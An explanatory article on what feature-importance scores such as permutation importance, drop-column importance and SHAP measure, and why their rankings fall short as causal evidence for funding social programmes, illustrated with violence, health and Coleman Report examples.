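# Feature-importance rankings as evidence for public spending

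## What does a feature-importance ranking measure?

A feature-importance ranking lists the inputs to a predictive model in order of how much each contributes to the model's predictions or to their accuracy. The idea comes from machine learning, where the most accurate models are often too complicated to read directly, and importance scores give a rough view of how such a model uses its inputs. Researchers and public agencies now compute the same scores for models of violence, illness, school failure and hunger, and some argue that the social conditions at the top of the list deserve public money. How far the list supports that argument depends on what the scores measure, which is narrower than the word "importance" suggests.

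### Models, features and error

A predictive model is a rule for estimating an unknown fact about a case from known ones. Suppose a city wants to forecast violent crime in each of its neighbourhoods. It has a table with one row per neighbourhood. Some columns hold the features, which are conditions in a given year, such as the poverty rate, the share of homes standing vacant and the number of bars. Another column holds the outcome, which is the number of violent crimes per 1,000 residents the following year. To train a model, an analyst uses an algorithm to search past rows for the rule whose predictions come closest to the recorded outcomes. The rule might be a weighted sum of the features, or it might combine the predictions of several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

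The prediction error is the gap between the model's guess and the outcome. A common measure is squared error. If the model predicts 9 crimes per 1,000 and the police record 12, the squared error for that neighbourhood is 9. The average squared error over neighbourhoods left out of training shows how well the model will do on new cases. Training is designed only to make prediction error small, so the rule may use any column that helps reduce it, regardless of why it helps.

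### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

One way to score a feature is to spoil it and see how much worse the predictions get. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, does this by shuffling. The analyst takes the finished model, deals the neighbourhoods' poverty rates out again at random so that each neighbourhood has some other neighbourhood's figure, leaves every other column alone, and measures the error again. The rise in error is the poverty rate's importance. In the notation of Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper introducing software for these methods,

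$$\text{PFI}_j = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $L$ is the error measure, $Y$ is the outcome, $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. A single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky, so analysts repeat it and average. Some divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. On the ratio that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer, a score of 2 means that the error doubles when someone scrambles the feature, and a score of 1 means that it stays the same.

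Drop-column importance removes the feature altogether. The analyst deletes the poverty column, trains a fresh model on what is left, and compares its error with that of the full model:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Drop-column importance, which researchers call LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), requires retraining the model once for each feature. Shuffling a column feeds wrong values to the model already trained, whereas dropping it lets the algorithm fit a new model using whatever substitutes remain. A feature therefore scores well under LOCO only if the other columns cannot replace it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that, under squared error and with the best possible models, drop-column importance equals the average variance that remains in the prediction when every other feature is known.

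### The SHAP value

SHAP works on one prediction at a time. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the model's features, and the amount to divide is the difference between this case's prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the method its name and present form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

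The procedure in words: start from the average prediction, knowing nothing about the neighbourhood. Reveal its features one by one, and note how far the expected prediction moves each time. The movement when the poverty rate comes to light is poverty's contribution, but its size can depend on what was already known. So go through every possible order of revealing the features and average poverty's contributions over all of them. In symbols, with $p$ features,

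$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that excludes $j$. The term $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

The averaging matters because order can change a feature's contribution a great deal. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* gives the example of a model that predicts survival on the Titanic. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, fare and cabin class can each raise or lower the prediction, depending on the order.

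In a simple example with two features, each neighbourhood has either high or low poverty and either high or low vacancy, and the four combinations are equally common. The model predicts 14 violent crimes per 1,000 residents where both are high, 8 where only poverty is high, 6 where only vacancy is high and 4 where both are low, so the average prediction is 8. Where both are high, the prediction is 6 above the average, leaving a difference of 6 to divide between poverty and vacancy.

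If poverty is revealed first, the expected prediction rises from 8 to 11, the average of 14 and 8, so poverty contributes 3. Revealing vacancy then raises it from 11 to 14, so vacancy also contributes 3. If vacancy is revealed first, the expected prediction rises from 8 to 10, the average of 14 and 6, so vacancy contributes 2 and poverty then contributes 4. Averaging the two orders gives poverty (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and vacancy (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. These must sum to the total rise from 8 to 14, and they do, since 3.5 + 2.5 = 6.

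The same arithmetic for all four kinds of neighbourhood gives this:

| Neighbourhood | Prediction | SHAP value of poverty | SHAP value of vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High poverty, high vacancy | 14 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| High poverty, low vacancy | 8 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Low poverty, high vacancy | 6 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Low poverty, low vacancy | 4 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Average of absolute values | | 3 | 2 |

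The last row turns the values for single predictions into a ranking. The positive and negative values in each column average to zero, so analysts average their absolute values instead. By this measure, called mean absolute SHAP, poverty ranks first at 3 crimes per 1,000 residents and vacancy second at 2. Without the signs, the ranking no longer shows whether a feature pushes predictions up or down.

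Lundberg and Lee argued for Shapley's rule by proving that it is the only additive way to split a prediction among features that meets three requirements. The credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a feature absent from the input must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The first requirement matters for social data because it makes the rule divide the whole difference among the columns the analyst happened to collect. If police staffing affects crime and the table has no column for it, staffing gets no credit, and columns that move with it can pick up its share. The Titanic chapter raises a more basic doubt about whether the rule suits its new use, because a game theorist wants to split the payoff among the players, whereas a modeller wants to know how the players affect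 it.

Mean absolute SHAP also differs from the two error-based scores because its calculation does not use actual outcomes once training is over. Burk and colleagues note of one software package that its SHAP-based ranking summarises importance on the scale of the model's predictions. A model that has fitted noise in its training rows will still produce a clear SHAP ranking, and only a check on fresh cases would reveal that the top-ranked features predict nothing.

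Averaging also hides large effects that occur in few cases. Suppose the crime model also included a condition that is found in one neighbourhood in a hundred and raises the prediction there by 20 crimes per 1,000, independently of the other features. Its SHAP value would be 19.8 in that neighbourhood and −0.2 in the other ninety-nine, so its mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.4, a fifth of vacancy's. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for tree models and used it partly to find such cases. In a model of deaths over twenty years among 14,407 Americans, the individual explanations revealed risk factors that were rare but severe. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) reports that ranking by the mean absolute value is nonetheless standard practice, and warns that relying too much on averages may be especially troublesome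 when the purpose is fairness.

### What the scores come to in a linear model

The three measures are easiest to compare when the model is a weighted sum of independent features. Each feature $x$ has a coefficient $b$, the amount the prediction rises when $x$ rises by one unit. It also has a mean and a standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely the neighbourhoods' values of $x$ spread around that mean.

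The SHAP value of the feature is then $b(x - \text{mean})$, as Lundberg and Lee showed. The order in which features are revealed makes no difference, because revealing $x$ always replaces $b$ times the mean with $b$ times the actual value in the expected prediction. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore $|b|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that distance is about $0.8s$, so the score is roughly $0.8|b|s$.

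Permutation importance under squared error is $2b^2s^2$. Shuffling replaces a neighbourhood's value $x$ with another neighbourhood's value $x'$, which shifts the prediction by $b(x' - x)$. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, or $2s^2$, so the average squared shift is $2b^2s^2$, all of which is added error. More generally, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that in any model that adds up a separate term for each feature, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term. Unlike the simple SHAP formula, this result does not require the features to be independent.

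Drop-column importance is $b^2s^2$, half the permutation importance. Without the column, the model can do no better than use the feature's mean, which leaves an error with the variance of one draw. In the two-feature example, if the model predicts perfectly, shuffling raises the error by 20 for poverty and 10 for vacancy, and retraining without each one raises it by 10 and 5, respectively.

Every one of these formulas contains both $b$ and $s$. Take a linear crime model in which each percentage point of poverty adds 0.2 crimes per 1,000 and each percentage point of vacancy adds 0.5, while poverty has a standard deviation of 10 points across neighbourhoods and vacancy only 2:

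| | Coefficient $b$ | Spread $s$ | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | Drop-column importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 0.2 | 10 | 1.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Vacancy rate | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |

A one-point rise in vacancy changes the prediction two and a half times as much as a one-point rise in poverty. Poverty still ranks first on every measure because it varies much more between neighbourhoods. In a city with the same coefficients where poverty varied by only 2 points, its mean absolute SHAP would be 0.32 and vacancy would rank first. A condition that is the same in every neighbourhood scores zero, however harmful it is.

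Multiplying by the spread cancels the units, so an analyst can compare a percentage with a count of bars or a distance in kilometres. But the score then depends on both how steeply the prediction responds to a feature and how much that feature varies across the places in the data. Poverty's two-to-one lead under SHAP also becomes four to one under the error-based measures, which square the same product, so the size of a gap between ranks cannot be compared across methods.

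Real features are seldom independent, and different methods agree less when features depend on one another. *Explainability in machine learning*, by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England, reports simulations in which common methods recovered the true order of feature importance almost perfectly when the features were independent, but often got it badly wrong when they were even mildly correlated.

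### Reliance, information and effect

"Importance" can mean that a model relies on a feature, that the feature carries information about the outcome in the population, or that changing it would change the outcome. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate meanings like these by asking what it would take for a feature to have no importance. A model does not rely on a feature if the model's output stays the same whatever value the feature takes. A feature carries no information if knowing it does not improve the best possible prediction. A factor has no effect if changing its value does not change the outcome.

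Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP, as analysts usually compute them, measure how much one trained model relies on each column. Fisher and colleagues chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" to make this plain. Reliance shows which columns need careful measurement and what circumstances might make the model fail. But a model's reliance on a column can differ from the information the column provides, as an example from Raskutti and colleagues shows. Suppose two agencies supply identical poverty figures, the table holds both columns, and the model gives each half the weight. Shuffling either column damages the predictions, so the model relies on both. Yet analysts could drop either column without losing information, since the other holds the same figures. Another equally accurate model might use only one of them, and the unused column would then score zero under permutation.

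How much information a feature carries depends on the population the cases come from. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) frames importance as the value a feature provides for predicting the outcome under a given joint distribution of features and outcomes. A correct ranking for one city can therefore fail to carry over to a city with a different mix of neighbourhoods. Importance also depends on whether one means the information a feature has by itself or the information it adds to the others. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two features, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. A Shapley-based score still gave the other feature a share of the credit. They count this as a flaw because it can lead a scientist to a false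 discovery. Du and colleagues are more accepting of credit for overlapping signals. In their view, someone choosing which data to buy should treat a duplicate signal as worthless, but someone auditing a model may want to see every channel that carries it.

A funding argument is usually about a factor's causal effect, which is the change in the outcome that would follow from changing the factor while leaving the outcome's other causes alone. In the notation of causal inference, $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X = x))$ is the distribution of outcomes if someone sets $X$ to $x$, whereas $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. Training data on neighbourhoods as they are show the second distribution directly. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's own documentation,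 likewise distinguishes prediction tasks from causal tasks. A forecast needs only a stable pattern and assumes that people will go on behaving as they have, whereas a decision about what to change has to account for people behaving differently. Burk and colleagues also state flatly that feature importance does not imply a causal effect.

Confounders, proxies and mediators can make a feature's rank overstate or understate its effect on the outcome. A confounder influences both a factor and the outcome. If a factory closure empties houses and also raises violence, vacancy and violence will rise together even if neither affects the other. A proxy is a feature that predicts because it stands in for something else, as the share of pupils on free school meals stands in for household income. A mediator is a condition through which an earlier cause acts. If poverty raises violence by leaving houses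 empty, vacancy is the mediator. A model that already has the vacancy rate may then gain nothing from the poverty rate, even though reducing poverty would reduce violence.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a factor's values are assigned at random, as in a randomised trial, the factor carries information about the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome. Neighbourhood poverty is not assigned at random, so an analyst with an ordinary table of neighbourhood conditions needs another reason to think that a high-ranking feature is a cause.

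## How are these rankings used to argue for social programmes?

Funding arguments based on rankings start from a model that predicts a social problem well. An analyst ranks the model's features, finds a social condition such as poverty near the top, and concludes that public money should go towards it. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The model predicts the outcome accurately.
2. Factor F ranks near the top of the model's features.
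3. Therefore F matters, in the sense that improving F would improve the outcome.
4. Therefore the government should fund programmes that address F.

A test on new cases can show that the model is accurate, and the ranking shows that the model relies on F. Neither shows that improving F would improve the outcome, which is a causal claim. Words such as "influential" and "driver" blur the difference, so an analyst can move, without adding any evidence, from saying that the model relies on F to saying that F affects the outcome.

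Even when a causal effect is proven, the funding decision also depends on how far a programme can change F and at what cost. Suppose the coefficients of the linear crime model in the previous section were causal effects, so that each percentage point of poverty caused 0.2 crimes per 1,000 residents and each point of vacancy caused 0.5. Poverty ranked first on every measure. But if the same budget could lower either poverty by one point or vacancy by two, spending it on poverty would prevent 0.2 crimes per 1,000 residents, while spending it on vacancy would prevent 1.0, five times as many.

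### Violence in Cleveland and Detroit

In February 2026 the Center for Poverty & Inequality Research at the University of California, Davis, published a policy brief that follows this pattern, *Socioeconomic Features Among Strongest Predictors of Neighborhood-Level Violence*. In it, Pear, Smirniotis and Kagawa described a model of violence in two cities that had lost much of their industry. They advised policymakers to "consider boosting socioeconomic support" for the neighbourhoods with the most violent crime, and headed their discussion with the statement that neighbourhood-level interventions were likely to help reduce it. They had published the underlying analysis three months earlier in *Injury Epidemiology*, as *Predicting neighborhood-level violence from features of the physical and social environment* (2025).

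The analysis covered 177 census tracts in Cleveland (small areas with a median population of about 2,100) and 297 in Detroit. For each tract, the researchers gathered 55 features for 2011 to 2019, describing its buildings, public services, housing turnover, incomes, population and history of discriminatory lending. The main outcome was the number of homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults that police recorded per square mile. Detroit's crime records lacked accurate locations, so the main results come from Cleveland. The model was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of earlier trees.

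The researchers trained the model on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and recorded counts was 0.89 for all violent crime and 0.65 for violent crime involving a firearm, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If the random split separated years rather than whole tracts, the model had already seen many of the test tracts in other years, which would make them easier to predict. The researchers then used SHAP to rank the features, with these results for Cleveland:

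| Violent crime | Score | Violent crime with a firearm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifamily homes per square mile | 0.176 | Buildings graded D or F for quality, per square mile | 0.141 |
| Road network density | 0.111 | Multifamily homes per square mile | 0.103 |
| Commercial buildings per square mile | 0.088 | Percentage white | 0.099 |
| Percentage using public transport | 0.053 | Percentage of schoolchildren in private school | 0.076 |
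| Percentage below 150% of the poverty line | 0.053 | Percentage unemployed | 0.073 |
| Percentage white | 0.035 | Percentage of properties behind on tax | 0.062 |
| Racial residential segregation | 0.034 | Commercial buildings per square mile | 0.062 |
| Single-family homes per square mile | 0.034 | Median home sale price | 0.053 |
| Percentage of homes occupied by renters | 0.034 | Road network density | 0.049 |
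| Percentage of households headed by women | 0.030 | Percentage out of the labour force | 0.046 |

The brief's title and advice focus on socioeconomic features, but multifamily homes score more than three times as high as poverty in the ranking for violent crime. In the journal article, the researchers wrote that they were surprised to find many socioeconomic measures below land use. If a high rank were a reason for spending, Cleveland should first thin out its two- to four-family houses, roads and shops. It should also try to attract white residents, since a larger white share went with lower predicted violence. Nobody proposes these policies, because people pick poverty from the list and pass over road density based on what they already believe about the causes of violence and what it is acceptable for a city to try to change.

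Limiting the argument to factors that policy can change would not be enough to defend it, because knowing that a factor can be changed doesn't show what would happen to violence if someone changed it. Such factors would also include a city's housing stock and road network. In the journal article, Pear and colleagues did suggest that future studies look at important features that are also modifiable.

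The researchers suggested that land use ranked high because dense, commercial areas may be a better proxy than poverty for low collective efficacy, meaning that neighbours there trust one another less and are less willing to step in when trouble starts. If so, removing multifamily homes would not improve safety unless trust rose as well. Crowding may also partly explain the ranking. The outcome is crimes per square mile, which will be higher in a crowded tract even if each resident faces only an average risk, and multifamily homes and roads per square mile are both signs of crowding.

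The latitude and longitude of the tract also ranked in the top ten features for violent crime. The researchers left them out of the published list because they had added them to control for location. If the coordinates were included, the percentages of renters and of households headed by women would drop out of the top ten.

In the journal article, the researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating" and offered the top-ranked features as candidates for causal research. They also reported that poverty was so highly correlated with other tract conditions that they could not separate their roles. The brief omits these cautions. It also lists the features that ranked highest for homicide, including the percentage of Black residents, without the article's warning that the homicide models predicted poorly in both cities and that readers should treat their rankings as only suggestive. The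 argument therefore fails for homicide, because it relies on the claim that the model is accurate.

More support for poor neighbourhoods may still reduce violence. Pear and colleagues cited other research linking poverty and unemployment with crime, and other researchers have run trials of repairing derelict lots and houses. The recommendation would have to be based on evidence of that kind, since neither the article nor the brief tested an intervention.

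### Antenatal care, health insurance and overdose deaths

Health researchers use rankings in much the same way. Adem, Alhur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling predictors of incomplete antenatal care utilization among reproductive-age women in Ethiopia*, used a national survey from 2019 to predict which of 3,979 recent mothers had made fewer than four antenatal visits. Kassie, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of community-based health insurance enrollment among reproductive-age women in Ethiopia*, used the same survey to predict which of 9,013 women had joined a local insurance scheme. Tiruwa, Ghimire and Shah (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health and Fentanyl Overdose Mortality Across US Counties*, predicted overdose deaths in 975 counties. All three teams ranked features with SHAP and went on to recommend programmes:

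| Study | Highest-ranked features | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Adem and colleagues | Being in the richest group, secondary or higher education, urban residence, primary education | Outreach, mobile health services or targeted subsidies for rural, poor, less educated and pastoralist women |
| Kassie and colleagues | Urban or rural residence, wealth, age of the household head | Media coverage of the scheme, and priority for older groups |
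| Tiruwa and colleagues | Disability, hypertension, smoking, households without a vehicle | More addiction treatment, first in 127 counties with no psychiatrist |

In the antenatal study, the ranking gives some idea of which women miss visits, which helps in deciding whom to reach. It offers no evidence about mobile clinics, because the survey data had no features describing health facilities. Adem and colleagues took that idea from other work on herding communities, who move with the seasons while clinics stay in one place. The model's accuracy was also modest: it classified 68.8% of the women in the test set correctly, while assuming that every woman had completed her visits would have been right for about 58%. They also warned that SHAP can mislead when features are correlated and can reflect a model's internal biases.

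The insurance study shows that a programme can differ greatly from the ranked factor it is supposed to address. The feature was a woman's exposure to the media in general, but the researchers recommended more coverage of the insurance scheme. The direction of the relationship is also unclear, since the researchers state in one passage both that media exposure raises the likelihood of enrolment and that it lowers it. Greater wealth lowered the predicted likelihood, but the researchers did not recommend reducing wealth.

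Their headline accuracy of about 92% should also be treated with caution. Only a fifth of the women had enrolled, so the researchers used a common technique to add 5,353 artificial cases of enrolled women. Before that step, the model was right 82.5% of the time, and predicting "not enrolled" for everyone would have been right 79.7% of the time. The number added was exactly enough to balance the whole sample, rather than the training portion alone. Some of the artificial cases may therefore have ended up in the test data, where they would have made the model look more accurate than it is on real women.

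The overdose recommendation does not follow from the ranking. A county's lack of psychiatrists was one of the 25 features, but it was not among the four that Tiruwa and colleagues reported as leading the list. Hypertension ranked second, yet they did not recommend treating it to prevent overdoses. They based their recommendation on a separate comparison, in which overdose deaths were 79% above the number expected from population in counties without a psychiatrist and 17% above it in the others. The comparison did not adjust for other differences between counties, and 101 of the 127 counties without psychiatrists also belonged to a group with more poverty, disability and smoking, which could account for some or all of the gap. Tiruwa and colleagues nonetheless wrote that a lack of treatment may raise mortality beyond the other social risks.

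Tiruwa and colleagues acknowledged that a single year of county data cannot prove cause and effect, and Kassie and colleagues gave a similar warning about their survey. Both teams listed the warning among their limitations but did not change their recommendations to reflect it.

### When social conditions rank low

The same argument can be used against social spending. *Machine Learning with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification* (Kung, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 179,752 American adults aged 35 or over to build models that identify who has diagnosed diabetes. Nine of the survey's questions covered social conditions, including food insecurity, loneliness and difficulty paying bills.

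The researchers rated each model by the probability that it gives a random person with diabetes a higher score than a random person without it. Guessing at random would get 0.5, and their fullest model got 0.811. In the SHAP ranking for that model, self-rated general health and body mass index ranked highest. Food insecurity and emotional support were the only social conditions in the top 20, and each had less than a tenth of the weight of general health.

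Kung and colleagues also ran a version of the drop-column test, removing all nine social questions at once from a model that also used age, sex and other demographic features, access to care and health behaviour. The score fell from 0.7429 to 0.7416. When they applied the models unchanged to 161,092 respondents from the following year, the social questions again added almost nothing.

If a high rank in an accurate model justifies spending on a condition, then food insecurity's low rank implies that it does not matter and that food programmes do not deserve the money. Kung and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, and their other results give a reason to doubt it. After adjusting for demographic features and the other social conditions, they found that people whose food always ran out had 39% higher odds of diabetes than people whose food always lasted. Recipients of benefits from the federal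 Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) had 34% higher odds than non-recipients.

The researchers saw no contradiction between these associations and the low ranking. A condition can be associated with a disease and still add little to a model if other features already carry the same information, or if the association is too weak to separate people with the disease from people without it. The SNAP figure is an example of the second reason. If 17 in 100 people without the benefit have diabetes, 34% higher odds means that between 21 and 22 in 100 otherwise similar recipients have it. Across a whole country that difference would mean a great many cases, but the best guess for any one person is still "no diabetes".

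The associations also cannot show which programmes to fund. SNAP is itself a social programme, and its association with diabetes more likely reflects recipients' low income than any harm from food assistance. Some of the highest-ranked features may be results of diabetes. A routine checkup in the past year was among the ten most influential features, and Kung and colleagues cautioned that measures of healthcare use may partly reflect an existing diagnosis.

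### How common the inference is

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining individual predictions. Nearly all the papers used the scores to judge how strongly features influenced the outcome or its prediction. The reviewers classified 42.5% as treating explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome. By their rules, a paper may state that a feature increases the predicted probability that a customer will leave, but not that the feature increases customer departures.

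To count as misuse, a paper had to meet four conditions:

- It neither limited its interpretation to the model nor warned readers against causal or real-world interpretations.
- It contained passages suggesting a relationship between the features and the real outcome.
- It drew managerial advice directly from the explanations.
- It received a severity rating of 4.

The last condition is puzzling because the scale in the review's coding instructions stops at 3. The reviewers and the language model GPT-5.2 both labelled the papers, and the reviewers re-examined those on which the labels differed.

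The 42.5% is not the share of papers that made causal claims. The review is not about causality, according to its coding instructions, and even the wording "X is associated with higher Y" counts if Y is the real outcome. But a single explicit warning exempts a paper, whatever it goes on to recommend. The two Ethiopian studies and the overdose study all contain such warnings, so they would probably not have been counted.

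The figure also covers only business research, in fields such as management, economics and supply chains. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. Wang and colleagues did not sample studies of violence, health or schooling, so their result cannot show how often researchers in those fields do the same.

The reviewers accept using explanations to find ideas worth testing, but they object to treating the explanations as tests of those ideas, partly because even accurate models sometimes gave the wrong ranking in their simulations. As an example of better practice, they cite a 2023 study of restaurant survival by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to pick out potentially important features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

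## What did earlier attempts to rank causes by variance explained teach?

Social scientists ranked conditions by their contribution to a model long before SHAP existed. In the 1960s the usual score was the share of variance explained. The variance of an outcome measures how widely it differs from case to case. A model's R² is the fraction of that variance that its predictions account for. If adding school spending to a model of test scores raises R² from 0.20 to 0.25, researchers say that spending explains a further 5% of the variance. In 1966 a famous American study of schools used such shares to judge what mattered for pupils' achievement. Fifty years later, health researchers used similar shares to support a set of weights for the causes of good health. Many readers took both sets of numbers as advice on where to spend.

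### School resources in the Coleman Report

Congress commissioned the Equality of Educational Opportunity study as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The sociologist James Coleman led the study, which soon became known as the Coleman Report. Its main data file holds answers from 567,148 pupils, 44,193 teachers and 3,941 principals. To see how much schools mattered, Coleman's team first measured how much of the variance in achievement was explained by conditions they regarded as prior to a school's resources, such as its region and its pupils' social background. Adding school resources raised the explained variance very little. According to Chalkbeat's *50 years ago one report introduced Americans to the black-white achievement gap*, the headline finding was that family background, not schools, explained most of the gap in achievement between white and Black pupils.

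Many people concluded from a low score that school resources make little difference. The same inference would count against food programmes in the diabetes study.

In 1968 two economists at the University of Wisconsin, Cain and Watts, in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, objected to the method. They accepted the description of unequal education and called it a crucial contribution. Their complaint was that a share of variance cannot tell a policymaker what would happen if a school had more of something. They wrote the share that a feature explains on its own, after all the others have had their turn, as

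$$U_j = \frac{b_j^2\, s_j^2\,(1 - R^2_{\text{aux},j})}{s_y^2}.$$

Here $b_j$ and $s_j$ are the feature's coefficient and standard deviation, as before, and $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. $R^2_{\text{aux},j}$ comes from a separate regression and measures how well the other features predict this one.

This "unique contribution" is the feature's drop-column importance in a linear model, divided by the variance of the outcome. When an analyst deletes feature $j$ and refits, the other features replace the part of $j$ that they can predict. The remaining part has variance $s_j^2(1 - R^2_{\text{aux},j})$. The new model's predictions lose $b_j$ times that part, so its average squared error rises by $b_j^2 s_j^2(1 - R^2_{\text{aux},j})$. With independent features, $R^2_{\text{aux},j}$ is zero and the rise is the $b_j^2 s_j^2$ given earlier.

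In the earlier linear crime model, poverty had a drop-column importance of 4 and vacancy had 1. If the two rates had a correlation of 0.8 across neighbourhoods, each would predict 64% of the other's variance, and their scores would fall to 1.44 and 0.36. A percentage point of either would still change the prediction by the same amount as before.

### Units that no policy comes in

To compare a poverty rate with a vacancy rate, an analyst has to decide how many points of one to set against how many points of the other. The formula for $U_j$ fixes this ratio implicitly. It gives the square of the coefficient that the analyst would get after measuring the outcome in standard deviations and the feature in units of its standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - R^2_{\text{aux},j}}$. In the crime example, the unit is 6 points for poverty and 1.2 points for vacancy. Cain and Watts called these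 units "dependency-discounted-deviations", or 3-D's, and asked whether a 3-D of one factor was as costly, as feasible or as appealing to Congress as a 3-D of another, which there is no reason to expect.

Critics objected almost as strongly to standardised coefficients, which use the standard deviation as the unit. The same criticism applies to modern rankings, because mean absolute SHAP also scales each coefficient of a linear model by the feature's spread.

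A defender could answer that a factor's spread shows how far the factor normally moves. If vacancy hardly varies between neighbourhoods, perhaps a city cannot change it much. Cain and Watts allowed that assuming fixed spreads may be reasonable for some natural processes, but they thought it absurd in a study meant to advise on policy, because the policies under discussion would change the spreads and correlations that the score takes as fixed.

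They also gave an everyday example. A person's weight depends on height and sugar consumption, and in most settings height explains more of the variance, but how much more is irrelevant to someone who wants to lose weight. They suspected that researchers had gradually come to use variance shares because the shares are proportional to a standard test statistic for whether a coefficient differs from zero. A large test statistic is evidence that an effect exists, but people read it as evidence that the effect is large.

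### Schools on wheels

Cain and Watts then built an example in which they fixed the true effects themselves. Pupils' outcomes were

$$y = 1 + x_1 + 2x_2 + u,$$

where $x_1$ is school quality, $x_2$ is family and neighbourhood background, and $u$ covers everything else. Both factors have a variance of 1, as does $u$, which is unrelated to either. So a unit of school quality always raises the outcome by 1 and a unit of background always raises it by 2. They asked readers to imagine that every school had wheels. The authorities could roll good schools towards well-off communities or towards poor ones, changing nothing about any school except its location.

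| Correlation between school quality and background | Variance of outcomes | Unique contribution of school quality | Unique contribution of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 9% | 38% |
| 0 | 6.0 | 17% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 19% | 75% |
| −0.9 | 2.4 | 8% | 32% |

The share of variance that school quality uniquely explains ranges from 2% to 19%, though its effect never changes. Cain and Watts thought that a society with some tendency to put its best schools in its best places would have a correlation between school quality and place of 0.5 to 0.9, where this share is smallest. Schools in such a society would appear to explain little. Yet moving schools until the correlation fell from 0.5 to −0.5 would halve the variance of outcomes, from 8 to 4, without improving any school. They warned that relying on variance shares risks "declaring a policy feeble simply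 because historically it was not vigorously applied".

The shares of variance also depend on the order in which a researcher enters the variables. At a correlation of 0.5, entering background first credits it with 78% of the variance and school quality with 9%. Entering school quality first credits it with 50% and background with 38%. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley's rule does, removes the dependence on order and gives school quality 30% and background 58%. But these averages still depend on how strongly school quality is correlated with background. If the authorities had assigned schools at random, the averages would be 17% for school quality and 67% for background.

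### What the same money buys

The alternative that Cain and Watts proposed was to decide what a policymaker would have to give up for a change in each factor, and then compare the results of giving up the same amount. In their example the policymaker wants to close the gap in average outcomes between Black and white pupils. Raising average school quality for Black pupils by one unit costs $5 billion, and raising average background by one unit costs $25 billion. They divided each effect by its cost:

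| | Effect of one unit | Cost of one unit | Effect per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School quality | 1 | $5 billion | 0.20 |
| Background | 2 | $25 billion | 0.08 |

Background has twice the effect per unit and, if the two factors are uncorrelated, explains four times as much variance. But money spent on school quality has two and a half times the effect of the same amount spent on background. Cain and Watts suggested that factors could also be compared by time, staff hours or "political capital", as long as the analyst names the unit and says why it matters to the decision. They argued that without such a unit, it is meaningless to ask which factor is stronger.

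They were careful about what the division can support. It assumes that effects and costs stay in proportion, but each further improvement usually costs more, so the figures hold only for changes close to what the data already contain. It also assumes that the coefficients are causal effects. They had built their example so that this was true, but the Coleman data came with no such guarantee. One strong predictor of Black pupils' achievement was the kind of schoolmates they had, which Coleman's team measured partly by whether the schoolmates' families owned encyclopedias. A reviewer of the study trusted that nobody would propose putting encyclopedias in every home. Cain and Watts replied that unless someone explained what encyclopedias stood for, whether intellectual atmosphere, money or parental attention, there was nothing else to propose either. Another strong predictor was a pupil's sense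 of control over his or her own fate, but doing well at school might produce that feeling.

Variance shares can mislead in favour of spending as well as against it. Coleman's team wrote that a given investment in better teachers would have the most effect in underprivileged areas, because teachers' characteristics explained more than 9% of the variance in achievement among Black pupils in the final year of school and 2% among white pupils. Cain and Watts pointed out that teachers could explain a large share of the variance and still have a small effect if the teachers of Black pupils varied a great deal in verbal skill while the pupils' own scores varied little. The recommendation may have been good, but the percentages do not measure what an investment would achieve.

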